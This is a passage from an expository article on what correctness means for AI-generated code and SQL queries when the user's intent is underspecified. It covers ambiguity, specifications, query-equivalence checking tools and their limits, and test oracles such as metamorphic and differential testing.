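# Specifying correctness for AI-generated queries, code and data transformations when the user's intent is underdetermined

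## What does it mean for generated code to be correct?

Large language models are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. They can turn a request in ordinary language into a program, a database query, or a script that cleans up a table. Whether the result is correct depends on what the person wanted, and people seldom write down everything they want. Software engineers have worked on this problem for decades, but it now also affects people who cannot program and programmers who do not read the code they receive.

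The small request "remove duplicates from a list" shows most of the problem. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one program keeps a single copy of each number and returns [1, 2, 3, 4]. Another drops every number that occurs more than once and returns [1, 3, 4]. Both run without an error. Someone preparing a mailing list wants the first program, since each customer should get one letter. Someone checking raffle tickets may want the second, because a repeated ticket number suggests a forgery and neither copy can be trusted. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) takes the example from HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that researchers use to score models.

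### Intent, request, specification, artifact

The user's *intent* is what they want the program to do, including what they have not said. The *request* is the sentence they type. A *specification* is a statement of what the program must do, precise enough to check a program against, though it may cover only part of the behaviour. The *artifact* is the query, program or data transformation that the AI system produces. In the mailing-list case, the intent is one letter per customer, the request is four or five words long, and the artifact is a line or two of Python. Nobody has written a specification, which is common.

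The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* puts intention and specification on separate levels and cites Turner's definition: "something is a specification when it is given correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". If a program doesn't match its specification, the program is wrong. Likewise, a specification is wrong if it doesn't match what the client intended, and people revise it when they discover the mismatch.

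Engineers therefore distinguish verification, which checks the artifact against the specification, from validation, which checks the specification against the intent. Course slides from UC Irvine, drawing on a 1984 article by the software engineer Barry Boehm, summarize these as "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" A mathematical proof that a program drops every repeated number would fully verify the program against that specification but would not help the person with the mailing list.

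*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) precisely defines when a request is ambiguous. Call each precise interpretation of a request a *reading*, and write F_I(x) for the output that reading I requires on input x. A request is ambiguous for code generation only when it has two plausible readings I and J, and some input x, such that F_I(x) ≠ F_J(x). For example, the keep-one and drop-all readings of a request to remove duplicates agree on [1, 2, 3, 4] but differ on [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], so the request is ambiguous. Intent is *underdetermined* when the request and its context together still fit several artifacts that behave differently. If the user has already mentioned forged raffle tickets, that context probably settles which reading they mean.

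### The forms a specification can take

The easiest specification to write is a test, meaning an input paired with its expected output. "[1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should give [1, 3, 4]" decides between the two readings, and a user who has never programmed can read it. But it doesn't specify the output for any other input, so the choice of tests matters. Hugging Face's copy of HumanEval has three tests for the duplicates problem. Programs for both readings pass two of them, because the inputs, the empty list and [1, 2, 3, 4], contain no repeats. Only the remaining test, which requires [1, 4, 5] from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4, 3, 5], distinguishes the two readings.

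An assertion is a condition that the computer checks while the program runs. A precondition is an assertion about the input, for instance that the list holds only whole numbers. A postcondition relates the output to the input once the program has finished. Endres and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, write postconditions for the duplicates request, and for the drop-all reading it produced this:

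`assert all(numbers.count(i) == 1 for i in return_list)`

Every number in the result must occur exactly once in the input. Unlike a single test, this condition applies to any list. It rules out [1, 2, 3, 4] because 2 occurs twice in the input, but an empty result also satisfies it. GPT-4's postcondition for the other reading, which keeps one copy of each number, is even looser. It only checks that the input and output contain the same count of distinct numbers, so a program that returned the list unchanged would pass.

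For the drop-all reading, *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) also requires every number that occurs exactly once in the input to appear in the result. This excludes the empty list but still allows [4, 3, 1] and [1, 1, 3, 4], because neither condition restricts the order of the result or how many times a number appears in it.

Logical contracts express conditions of this kind in languages designed for proof, such as Dafny and Verus, using phrases like "for every position in the list". A program verifier then tries to prove that the condition holds for all permitted inputs, without running the code. This is a much stronger guarantee than a runtime assertion, which catches a fault only when it occurs. But the proof covers only the conditions in the contract. A program that returns [4, 3, 1] could still be proved to satisfy the two conditions above. To rule out every wrong output, the contract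 has to require exactly the numbers that occur once, one copy of each, in their original order. It then fixes the output completely and is about as long as the program. Unless someone adds further conditions, it still doesn't specify how long the program may run or what happens when the input breaks the precondition.

Lahiri also describes a form of specification beyond contracts, written in a specialised language and complete enough for a tool to generate the code from it. Lahiri calls the automatic translation of informal wishes into any of these forms "intent formalization".

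### Queries, and the models that write them

Many requests concern a relational database, which stores data in tables. Each row is one record, such as a customer, and each column is one property, such as the customer's city. People query the database in a language called SQL. A filter keeps the rows that meet a condition. A join combines rows from two tables that share a value, for example matching customers to their orders by customer number. SQL marks a missing value as NULL, and comparing anything with NULL yields "unknown" rather than true or false.

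Suppose a table called `entries` has one column, `n`, holding the five numbers of the example. The two readings become:

`SELECT DISTINCT n FROM entries;`

`SELECT n FROM entries GROUP BY n HAVING COUNT(*) = 1;`

The `DISTINCT` query returns 1, 2, 3 and 4. The `GROUP BY` query groups equal values, keeps the groups of size one, and returns 1, 3 and 4. SQL doesn't guarantee the row order of either result unless the query includes `ORDER BY`.

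Filters and joins contain choices that are easier to miss. If a user asks for "customers outside Paris" and the query filters on `city <> 'Paris'`, the result omits every customer with a missing city, because comparing a missing value with 'Paris' gives "unknown" and the filter keeps only rows where the condition is true. An ordinary join of customers to orders drops customers who have never ordered anything, while a left join keeps them. The average number of orders per customer therefore depends on which join the query uses, and a user who sees only the average cannot tell which one it was.

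A language model that writes SQL usually receives the request along with the names of the tables and columns, and generates the query piece by piece as a likely continuation of that text. The user's purpose affects the query only as far as it appears in the text or follows from common usage. When the request is to remove duplicates, common usage favours keeping one copy. Lahiri gives a program that does this as the typical model response. The code Claude wrote for an Anthropic Python tutorial also keeps one copy, and Wolfram's built-in *DeleteDuplicates* function deletes all but the first occurrence. Keeping one copy is probably what most people who type the request want.

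### Correct relative to what?

"Correct" can mean that generated code satisfies a written specification, agrees with a reference answer, or does what the user intended. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring models, usually use the second standard. A person writes a program or, for databases, a *gold query*, and its output counts as right. The table applies each standard to four possible outputs for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4].

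| Output | Lahiri's two conditions | HumanEval's reference answer | Mailing-list user | Raffle user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | violated | differs | right | wrong |
| [1, 3, 4] | satisfied | matches | wrong | right |
| [4, 3, 1] | satisfied | differs | wrong | right, if order is irrelevant |
| [1, 1, 3, 4] | satisfied | differs | wrong | wrong: ticket 1 enters the draw twice |

The reference answer for this problem follows the less usual reading. The full prompt does give a model enough information to choose that reading, since it says "remove all elements that occur more than once" and includes a worked example with the output [1, 3, 4]. The sentence is less clear without the example, and *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) lists it among ambiguous problem statements. Another HumanEval problem asks for the "sorted unique elements" of a list, and its reference answer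 keeps one copy of each.

Researchers use reference answers because they cannot compute agreement with intent. Endres and colleagues acknowledge that no mechanical check can tie a postcondition to an informal description, so they treat the reference program and its tests as the ground truth for what the user wants. This is sensible for an experiment, but the resulting score measures agreement with whoever wrote the benchmark. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) describes a task that asks for the maximum value in a list mixing whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly wrote programs that return the largest number, whether whole or decimal. The benchmark's tests require the largest whole number, so these programs count as wrong, though many people who typed that request would have been content with them.

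### Why intent is underdetermined

Sometimes a request, such as "remove duplicates", has several readings because a word, a phrase or the grammar is ambiguous. The user knows which one they mean, and a single question or example would settle it.

Even when the user clearly wants one copy of each item, they may not have said which copy to keep. Richard Bird, writing about a standard function for removing duplicates, contrasts keeping elements in order of first appearance with returning the arrangement that comes earliest in dictionary order. On [2, 1, 2], these give [2, 1] and [1, 2]. On a mailing list, the choice of copy can determine which address is kept, because two entries for one customer may have different addresses. The user may also not have said what makes two entries the same. Wolfram's function accepts an optional test for this, but someone has to decide whether "Anna Berg" and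 "anna berg" should match.

A user's mistaken belief about the task is harder to deal with. Suppose a shop manager believes that identical rows in a sales table are typing errors, and asks for the duplicates to be removed, keeping one of each. Some of those rows are real sales to customers who bought the same item twice on the same day. The request is clear and the program follows it, but the revenue total comes out too low. Asking whether to keep one copy would not help, because the manager would say yes.

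The user may also have no settled preference yet. Someone merging two customer databases wants duplicates removed but has never considered how alike two records must be to count as one person. If the system asks whether "J. Smith, Leeds" and "John Smith, Leeds" should count as the same person, the user may not have an answer. People often form a view only after they have seen a few merged records and disliked some of them.

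Richter and Papadakis define an underspecified task as one with several feasible interpretations, including the intended program. That assumption suits requests with ambiguous wording or missing details. It fits the shop manager's request badly, because the program that would give the right revenue is not an interpretation of that request. When a user has not formed a preference, there is no single intended program to find yet. Any method that offers the user a choice among interpretations has the same limit.

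### Choices that matter and choices that do not

Every generated artifact makes choices that the user didn't specify, and for most of them any option would do. A program can find repeats with a loop or a dictionary, and the raffle user does not mind what order the valid tickets come out in. Other unstated choices matter a good deal. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) gives examples from Ansible, a language for configuring computers, where a generated program may install additional software, rely on a user account that does not exist, or set a file's owner without being asked. The paper proposes that the system describe such choices in terms the user can understand, because only the user can say whether they are acceptable.

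Both kinds of choice look identical in the request because the user left them out. The practical way to tell them apart is to show the user two results that differ and see whether the user cares about the difference.

Specifying everything would be a mistake. A specification that fixes a choice the user doesn't care about rejects good programs. For example, an exact comparison with [1, 3, 4] rejects [4, 3, 1], which the raffle user could also use. More detailed prompts can also make the code worse. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) analyses 47 problems on which less precise prompts consistently improved the generated code.

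### An old problem with fewer readers

The problem of unclear intent predates AI. Yang and colleagues open with Brooks's observation that deciding precisely what to build is among the hardest parts of making software. Developers have long used surveys, prototypes and focus groups to find out what clients want. A human programmer who is unsure can also ask a colleague, or may know the business well enough not to have to ask.

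According to Lahiri, people now examine less of the code that AI generates. The coding tools of 2021 suggested a line or a short block, and a developer looked at each suggestion before accepting it. Current agents write and test whole features, and in what Andrej Karpathy calls "vibe coding", developers accept the result with little or no review. A developer who reads `numbers.count(x) == 1` has a fair chance of noticing that it will remove both 2s, but one who never opens the file finds out only when customers stop receiving letters.

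Running the request several times and looking for disagreement can miss errors, because the programs can all behave alike and still be wrong. Richter and Papadakis tried this with three 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3, and grouped the resulting programs by their behaviour. For more than 10% of the tasks in MBPP, a benchmark of beginner-level Python problems, all the programs behaved alike and failed the benchmark's tests. When the task descriptions were deliberately vague, this happened on more than 50% of the tasks.

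## When do two queries or programs mean the same thing?

Grouping generated programs by their behaviour, as Richter and Papadakis did, requires a rule for when two programs behave alike. So does scoring a generated query against a gold query, or deciding whether two readings of a request differ. Comparing the text isn't enough, because the filters `age > 18` and `age + 4 > 22` look different but keep the same rows, while `id > 1` and `id > 2` look almost identical but can keep different rows. In an experiment in *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025), a plain text comparison recognised only 55% of the equivalent query pairs.

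### Agreement on every permitted input

Two programs P and P′ are *semantically equivalent* if P(x) = P′(x) for every permitted input x. A query takes the whole database as its input, so two queries Q and Q′ are equivalent if Q(D) = Q′(D) for every permitted database D. To disprove equivalence, it is enough to find one *counterexample database* on which the results differ. Matching results on any number of example databases don't prove equivalence, because two inequivalent queries can return the same results on all the data a shop holds today and different results after the next order is added.

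The rules a designer declares, called integrity constraints, determine which databases are permitted. A primary key, for instance, is a column (or a combination of columns) whose value is never missing and never repeats. Of the two earlier queries over the table `entries`, one keeps a single copy of each number and the other drops every number that appears more than once. If `n` is the primary key, no number repeats, so both queries return the whole table and are equivalent. Without the key, the table could contain 2 twice, in which case the first query would return 2 and the second would return nothing.

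He, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *VeriEQL*, measured what happens when a checker ignores these rules. They collected 23,994 user-submitted queries that had passed the tests on LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, and paired each with a correct query for the same exercise. Their checker, VeriEQL, found counterexamples for 3,586 pairs. When the researchers ran these pairs in the database system MySQL, 3,584 gave different results. The other two should also have differed, but didn't because of a bug in MySQL. When VeriEQL ignored the rules, it reported 11,390 counterexamples, of which only 2,754 were genuine. Most of the rest presumably broke a rule that real data would have to obey.

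### What counts as the same result

The definition also depends on what it means for two results to be equal. Two results are equal as *sets* if the same rows appear in both, however often. They are equal as *bags* if each row also appears the same number of times in both, and as *lists* if the rows are also in the same order. For the raffle, [1, 3, 4] and [4, 3, 1] are equal as bags but not as lists, while [1, 3, 4] and [1, 1, 3, 4] are equal as sets but not as bags.

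*A Symbolic Approach to Proving Query Equivalence Under Bag Semantics* (Zhou, Arulraj and colleagues, 2020) gives two queries whose results always match as sets, which ignore duplicate rows, but can differ as bags, which count them. The first query lists the department and location of every employee in departments numbered above 10. The second groups the same employees by department and location. If three employees share a department and location, the first query returns three identical rows and the second returns one. Database applications usually work with bags, so this difference would affect any later count of the rows. According to *SPOTIT* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025), the popular benchmark BIRD nevertheless compares results as sets.

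Checkers usually compare row order only if a query contains `ORDER BY`. VeriEQL ignores column names but compares values by position, so it allows a column to be renamed but not two columns to be swapped. Someone reading the output on a screen might object to the renaming but not the swap.

Ties are harder to handle. Suppose a user asks for the five latest orders and two orders tie for fifth place. The database may return either. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bound to be Complete*, leave out such queries because their meaning is not fixed. VeriEQL assumes that sorting the same rows always produces the same order. An and Rigger (2026), in *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation*, run both queries on a real database system and count them as different if their results differ, even if only because of a tie.

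Equivalence can depend on which database system runs the queries. An and Rigger compute the average age of two employees, aged 20 and 21, both with the built-in `AVG` function and by dividing the sum of the ages by their count. SQLite and PostgreSQL return 20.5 for `AVG` but 20 for the division, because they drop the fraction when dividing integers. MySQL returns 20.5 for both, and SQL Server returns 20 for both. VeriEQL, which has one fixed model of SQL, reports the two queries as equivalent, which is correct for MySQL and SQL Server but not for SQLite and PostgreSQL.

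Comparing general programs requires further decisions, such as whether a different error message or a difference in the last decimal place matters. Any judgment of equivalence depends on these decisions, and the right ones depend on what the user will do with the result.

### Why no algorithm settles every case

Program equivalence is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. To see why, suppose that, for any program P and input x, program A runs P on x, discards the result and returns 0, while program B returns 0 immediately. A and B are equivalent exactly when P eventually stops on x. An algorithm that decided equivalence for all programs would therefore also decide whether any given program stops on a given input, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

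Queries always finish, so proving that their equivalence is undecidable takes a different argument. Boris Trakhtenbrot supplied the main step in 1950. A table can hold a step-by-step record of a computation. A query that can express negation, as in "customers with no orders", can check this record and return a row only if it shows a correct run that ends. Such a query returns something on some database exactly when the computation stops. Deciding whether it is equivalent to a query that always returns nothing would again mean deciding whether a computation stops. SQL can express negation, so its equivalence problem is undecidable in general, as *Verifying SQL Queries using Theories of Tables and Relations* (Mohamed, Reynolds and colleagues, 2024) notes.

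This rules out a single procedure that correctly decides equivalence for every pair of queries, but many individual pairs are easy. If two queries are inequivalent, running both on all finite databases in order of size will eventually turn up a counterexample. If they are equivalent, the search never ends, because nothing indicates when it is safe to stop.

### Queries that can be compared by mapping

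An algorithm can always decide whether two queries are equivalent if both belong to a simpler class called *conjunctive queries*. A conjunctive query joins tables, keeps the rows in which certain columns equal each other or a fixed value, and returns some of the columns. It has no negation, no "or" and no totals. Ashok Chandra and Philip Merlin showed in 1977 that two conjunctive queries are equivalent, ignoring duplicate rows, exactly when each can be mapped to the other.

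Suppose a table `orders` records a customer and a product in each row. Query A asks for customers who have ordered something. Query B joins the table to itself and asks for customers who have an order and also have an order:

`SELECT DISTINCT customer FROM orders;`

`SELECT DISTINCT o1.customer FROM orders o1 JOIN orders o2 ON o1.customer = o2.customer;`

As patterns, A requires one row, (x, y), and B requires two, (x, y) and (x, z). Both return x. A mapping from one query to another replaces the first query's variables with the second's so that the first's output becomes the second's output, fixed values stay the same, and every row the first requires becomes a row the second requires. Replacing z with y maps B to A, and leaving every variable unchanged maps A to B. Mappings exist in both directions, so the queries are equivalent.

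A mapping from B to A guarantees that B returns everything A does, because it turns any match for A into a match for B. If A returns Anna because she ordered a lamp, the mapping fills both of B's rows with Anna's lamp order, so B returns her too. The converse also holds, and the proof treats A's pattern as a small database whose values are the letters x and y. A returns x on that database. If B does too, the way B's pattern fits the data is a mapping; otherwise, the database is a counterexample. A database with one row for each table mention in A is therefore enough to test whether B returns everything A does. The number of possible mappings can grow exponentially with the length of the queries (the problem is NP-complete), but most queries are short.

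The rule changes when duplicates count. Without `DISTINCT`, a customer with three orders appears three times in the result of A and nine times in the result of B, because B's join pairs each of the three orders with all three. Surajit Chaudhuri and Moshe Vardi showed in 1993 that conjunctive queries are equivalent as bags only if they are identical except for variable names. According to *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026), which builds on both results, the related question of whether one bag query always returns at least as many copies of each row as another is still open.

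### Searching with a solver

Real queries use more of SQL than this. Most current checkers therefore search for a counterexample up to some maximum table size, with the help of an *SMT solver*. This is a program that takes a formula and searches for values that make it true, using built-in rules for numbers and other kinds of data. (The letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories".)

Klopfenstein and colleagues explain the method with two queries over a table `r`:

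`SELECT id FROM r WHERE id > 1`

`SELECT id FROM r WHERE id > 2`

Set the maximum size to one row. The checker doesn't fill in the row but leaves its id as an unknown, x. Let a stand for the first query's result and b for the second's, with "none" for an empty result. In a slightly simplified notation, where → means "if … then" and ∧ means "and", the checker writes down what each query does:

(x > 1 → a = x) ∧ (x ≤ 1 → a = none)

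(x > 2 → b = x) ∧ (x ≤ 2 → b = none)

The checker then adds the condition a ≠ b and passes all three lines to the solver. If x is 1 or less, both results are empty. If x is 3 or more, both queries return x. Only x = 2 satisfies all three lines, with a = 2 and b = none. The solver returns this value, and the checker turns it back into a database with one table, which has a single row whose id is 2. Running both queries on that table confirms that their results differ.

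The checker adds integrity constraints to the formula. If the schema required every id to be at least 3, the solver would find no value of x that satisfies the formula, and the queries would be equivalent on all permitted tables of at most one row. For a larger maximum size, the checker creates more unknown rows and marks each as present or deleted. The formula treats two results as equal bags when they have the same number of rows and each row occurs equally often in both. VeriEQL starts with one row per table and increases the maximum size until it finds a counterexample or ten minutes have passed.

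The formulas grow quickly. Ding and colleagues describe a pair of short queries that becomes a formula of 2,916 symbols for tables of one row and 18,001 symbols for tables of three. Their own checker, SQLution, avoids much of this by describing a query as a function f(t) that gives the number of copies of row t in the result. A filter multiplies this number by 1 or 0, and putting two results together adds their numbers. Suppose one query returns the hotels with fewer than four stars and then, in addition, the hotels that cost less than 500, while another returns only the former. Writing hotel(t) for the number of copies of t in the table and square brackets for a condition that counts as 1 or 0, the two functions are:

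f₁(t) = hotel(t) × [star < 4] + hotel(t) × [price < 500]

f₂(t) = hotel(t) × [star < 4]

The solver only has to find a row where f₁(t) ≠ f₂(t), and any hotel cheaper than 500 satisfies this. This formula has 26 symbols, compared with 179 for the row-by-row version. SQLution's size limit also counts only distinct rows, so a table with two identical rows fits within a limit of one. SQLution can therefore distinguish `SELECT a FROM r` from `SELECT DISTINCT a FROM r` at a limit of one, while the row-by-row method needs a limit of two. SQLution handled all 997 query pairs derived from the Spider benchmark, including 271 inequivalent ones. Polygon, an earlier checker, handled 716 pairs, including 162 inequivalent ones.

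### Provers and refuters

VeriEQL and SQLution are *refuters*. They can show that two queries differ, but not that they agree on databases of every size, which is what a *prover* tries to certify. Cosette, an early tool, combined the two. As Mohamed and colleagues describe it, Cosette tries to prove equivalence by translating both queries into algebra, simplifying the expressions and checking whether they match. To refute equivalence, it uses a solver to search small tables. It doesn't support missing values or arithmetic, so it can't handle a good deal of ordinary SQL.

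SPES, the prover that Zhou and colleagues built, shows that two queries are equivalent by pairing up their rows. It first proves that the queries always return the same number of rows, so each row in one result can be paired with a row in the other. It then uses a solver to prove that paired rows are always identical. In their example, one query sums salaries by location for the department whose number plus five is 15. The other sums them by location and department for department 10. SPES can prove these equivalent because both filters select only department 10, so grouping by department as well changes nothing.

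SPES proved that 95 of 232 query pairs from the tests of Apache Calcite, a toolkit for making queries faster, were equivalent. All 232 were supposed to be. SPES needs queries of similar structure and can't prove equivalence if, for example, one has more joins than the other, so a failed proof doesn't show that the queries differ. But pairs that are supposed to be equivalent may not be. VeriEQL showed that four of 397 pairs from a later version of the same tests were not equivalent, and Calcite's developers confirmed that bugs caused three of them.

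An and Rigger's refuter, SQLWitness, fills small tables with values that are likely to matter and runs both queries in the database system itself, without using a solver. For whole numbers, it starts with 0, 1 and a missing value, then includes each number that appears in the queries and the numbers just below and above it. A filter `age >= 20` contributes 19, 20 and 21. For `id > 1` and `id > 2`, the candidates include 2, the only whole number on which the two filters disagree. The tables grow as the search continues, and by default the search stops after 19 consecutive rounds in which no condition in the queries has produced a new outcome.

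On 26,665 pairs, SQLWitness took an average of 0.12 seconds per pair and refuted more pairs than existing tools on each of six benchmarks. Every counterexample it reports is real on the system in question, including the `AVG` case that VeriEQL gets wrong. If it finds no counterexample, it reports only that the pair is "potentially equivalent". This is a weaker result than VeriEQL's because SQLWitness hasn't checked all the tables of any given size. An and Rigger suggest running it first, then using a slower solver on the pairs it doesn't refute.

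### How many rows are enough?

A refuter that finds nothing up to five rows per table has not ruled out a counterexample with six. For some queries, however, it is possible to calculate a size beyond which no search is needed. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* begins with two queries for the names of VIP customers. The first returns each name once:

`SELECT DISTINCT name FROM Customer WHERE type = 'vip'`

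The second removes duplicates from pairs of customer number and name, and only then drops the number:

`SELECT name FROM (SELECT DISTINCT cid, name FROM Customer WHERE type = 'vip') D`

The queries agree on any table with one row, since both return the name or both return nothing. If the table has two VIP customers, numbers 1 and 2, both named Anna Berg, the first query returns "Anna Berg" once and the second returns it twice. One row is therefore not enough to check whether the queries are equivalent, although the classical results for conjunctive queries would suggest that it is, because each query mentions the table only once. Those results cover queries that remove all duplicates or none, and the second query removes only some.

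The paper proves that two inequivalent queries of this mixed kind disagree on some database with at most 2^w × |Q| rows. Here |Q| is the number of table mentions in the query, counting repeated mentions of the same table separately. A column affects the number of copies in the answer if a different value in it can add another copy, and w is the largest number of such columns in any single table mention. Columns that neither query reads together add at most one to this count. If the queries have different values of w or |Q|, the larger value applies. In the VIP pair, only the customer number affects the number of copies, so w = 1, and each query has one table mention, so |Q| = 1. The bound is therefore 2¹ × 1 = 2 rows, which is the size of the counterexample.

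The factor of two comes from algebra. If N VIP customers in a database share one name, the first query returns the name once and the second returns it N times. The difference is N − 1, which is zero when N = 1 but not when N = 2. In general, there is one such number for each column that affects the number of copies, and the difference between the two queries is a polynomial in these numbers. The proof shows that this polynomial contains a term in which each number appears exactly once, and that no other term has a higher degree. By a theorem of Noga Alon, such a polynomial cannot be zero at every point where all the numbers are 1 or 2. Doubling some of the values is therefore always enough to expose a difference.

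If an exhaustive search up to this size finds no counterexample, the two queries are equivalent. This guarantee holds for conjunctive queries over tables without repeated rows, whether the queries use `DISTINCT` everywhere, nowhere or only in an inner block. It also holds for many schemas with primary keys and non-circular references between tables, and for some filters that compare a column with a fixed value, for example when all the filters on linked columns are strict and point in the same direction. Comparisons between two columns are covered only if keys determine both values. The theorem doesn't yet cover tables with repeated rows or conditions on totals, and it doesn't apply to queries with outer joins or negation, which aren't conjunctive.

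These bounds are small enough to be useful. One of the paper's examples joins orders, items and products to find customers who bought electronics. It compares a query that lists a customer once per product with one that lists them once per item ordered. Here w = 3 and |Q| = 3, so the bound is 24 rows in total, with at most eight in any one table. Within ten minutes, VeriEQL finished checking up to five rows per table for 71% of the LeetCode pairs it could not refute, and up to ten rows for 28%. A limit of eight would therefore be feasible for some queries of that difficulty but not others. The bound may also be higher than necessary. For one pair it is 16 rows, although three are enough to show that the queries differ.

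### When "checked" pairs turn out to differ

VeriEQL labels a pair of queries "checked" if it has finished searching at least the one-row tables and found no counterexample in the time allowed. He et al. examined all 34 checked pairs from a collection used in earlier research and found that seven were not equivalent. Two of the seven can only be told apart with more than 1,000 rows. In one of these two pairs, both queries look for airlines with more than 1,000 flights in a group, but one query groups flights by year, month and day of the month, and the other only by day of the month, so 5 March and 5 April fall into the same group. Both queries return nothing until the table has more than 1,000 flights, because no group can be larger than the table.

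The same researchers also inspected 50 of the 14,905 checked pairs from LeetCode and found all 50 equivalent. This is better evidence about queries that people write in practice, since one query in each pair came from a LeetCode user. But a sample of 50 with no errors is still compatible with an error rate of several per cent. He and colleagues believe that a few rows expose most mistakes in queries, but the airline example suggests that this fails when a condition on a count contains a large constant. A checker could at least warn the user when a query contains such a condition.

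### Language models as judges

Formal tools reject many queries because they don't support every SQL feature. Singh and Bedathur (2024), in *Can the Rookies Cut the Tough Cookie?*, built a test from students' answers to five complex questions in a university database assignment. The prover SQLSolver supported about 30% of the query pairs, and VeriEQL supported 2.8%. A language model produces an answer for any pair, so Singh and Bedathur asked several models, including GPT-4, whether the queries were equivalent. The best accuracy was 61% on the student queries and nearly 82% on an easier set derived from Spider.

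These figures are less impressive than they look because most pairs in both sets are equivalent. A judge that always answered "equivalent" would be right about 62% of the time on the student queries and 82% of the time on the easier set. Nearly all the models did well on equivalent pairs and badly on inequivalent ones. The exception was GPT-4, which handled inequivalent pairs quite well. In *Taming SQL Complexity*, a 2023 version of GPT-4 recognised 89% of equivalent pairs and 82% of inequivalent ones, but only 64% of its "not equivalent" answers were correct.

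All of these models are old, and current ones reason about code far better, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The bias towards "equivalent" would matter in any judge, because it leads the judge to accept wrong queries. If a model answers "not equivalent" and supplies a database as a counterexample, a user can check the counterexample by running both queries on it, however unreliable the model is. The answer "equivalent" has no comparable test unless the model also writes a proof that a program can verify.

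### A perfect match with a wrong reference

Even a full proof of equivalence shows only that a generated query matches a reference query. If the reference is wrong, the generated query is wrong in the same way. Klopfenstein and colleagues found such a case in the BIRD benchmark. The question asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein, so the query should exclude patients whose result is recorded as `-` or `+-`. The human-written reference query uses the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. SQL evaluates `'+-'` as a separate condition that is always false, so the query excludes only the patients with `-`.

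All ten AI systems in the study wrote queries that are not equivalent to this gold query. A query proven equivalent to it on databases of every size would return the wrong date of birth whenever the youngest patient it keeps has the result `+-`. The researchers report that when a generated query and the gold query disagree, the gold query is often wrong. An equivalence checker can find the disagreement and produce a small database that shows it, but someone who knows what the question meant still has to decide which answer on that database is right. Outside a benchmark, the person asking usually has no reference query.

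## How can a result be tested when nobody knows the right answer?

Suppose a shop owner asks an AI system for last year's total revenue and receives a query that returns $48,210. The owner doesn't know the total and has no query known to be correct to compare this one with. Elaine Weyuker described this difficulty in 1982, calling some programs "non-testable", including those "written in order to determine the answer in the first place".

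A test consists of an input, a program to run on it, and a way to decide whether the output is right. Software engineers call whatever makes that decision a *test oracle*, a term that William Howden introduced in 1978. The *test oracle problem* is the difficulty of obtaining one.

For a single run, an oracle is a function D(x, y) that takes an input x and an output y and returns true or false. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) allows this function to be partial, meaning it returns no verdict for some pairs. For example, the rule "revenue is never negative" rejects a total of −$300 but gives no verdict on $48,210. An oracle can also be wrong, by accepting a wrong output or rejecting a right one. In a month when refunds exceed sales, the revenue rule would reject the correct total.

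### Specified, derived, implicit and human oracles

Barr and colleagues distinguish four kinds of oracle. A *specified* oracle comes from a formal description of what the program must do, such as a postcondition. A *derived* oracle comes from other material, such as documentation, an earlier version of the program or a separate program for the same task. An *implicit* oracle detects behavior that would be a failure in almost any program, such as a crash. A *human* oracle is a person who judges the output.

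"The Oracle Problem in Software Testing: A Survey" covers 694 publications from 1978 to 2012. Of these, 317 deal with specified oracles and only 56 with what to do when no automatic oracle exists. But most testers in industry have no formal specification and check outputs by hand.

Implicit oracles give the shop owner little help. A query with a misspelled column name stops with an error, but one that counts the wrong orders runs normally. A person checking the result may know things about the shop that nobody has written down, but people are slow and make mistakes. In one experiment that the survey describes, a tool called Daikon monitored running Java programs and listed properties that seemed always to hold. People who sorted these properties into correct and incorrect misjudged half of the incorrect ones. In another experiment, people checked results faster and more accurately when the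 test data resembled real words instead of random characters. The shop owner would probably also find a table of three plausible orders easier to check than a table of meaningless values.

### Checking how the answer changes

*Metamorphic testing* compares two or more runs of the same program, so it doesn't need a known answer. The tester changes the input and checks that the output changes as it should. For example, if a program p computes the exponential function, then p(0.3) × p(−0.3) should equal 1, apart from rounding, because eᵃ × e⁻ᵃ = 1 for every number a. The tester can check this without knowing what p(0.3) should be.

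For example, adding one completed $20 order dated last year to a copy of the shop's database should raise the revenue query's result by $20. If the query returned $48,210 on the original database, it should return $48,230 on the copy, whether or not $48,210 was right.

This catches several common mistakes. A query that returns the average order instead of the sum will almost certainly fail. A query that uses `SUM(DISTINCT amount)` will also fail if the shop already has a $20 order, because it counts each amount only once. A query that joins orders to their items may count an order once per item, so adding a $20 order with two items would raise the total by $40. An order with one item would not reveal this mistake, so the tester has to choose the added order carefully.

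A wrong total can still pass the test. For example, a query that leaves out everything before June passes if the new order is dated July. It helps to check other relations too, such as whether the twelve monthly totals add up to the total for the year. The method also works when the output isn't a number. A search engine should find at least as many pages that match either of two phrases as pages that match one of them. According to Barr and colleagues, the main obstacle is finding such relations, which people usually work out by hand.

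Suppose the shop also has pending orders, which customers have placed but not yet paid for. Let C be the value of last year's completed orders and P the value of its pending ones. The right answer is C if revenue means completed orders only, and C + P if it means everything customers have ordered. Adding a completed $20 order raises both totals by $20, so a query for either reading passes the test, even though the totals differ by P.

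Adding a *pending* $20 order does distinguish the two queries, because only one total rises. But to turn this into a test, someone has to decide which result passes, and the request for "total revenue" doesn't specify whether pending orders count. A metamorphic relation that holds under both readings can't help choose between them, while one that holds under only one reading reflects a choice its author has already made.

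### Comparing independent programs

*Differential testing* runs two or more programs written for the same purpose on the same input and compares their outputs. Martin Davis and Weyuker called the additional program a pseudo-oracle. If two revenue queries return different totals for the same database, at least one is wrong for the owner's purpose.

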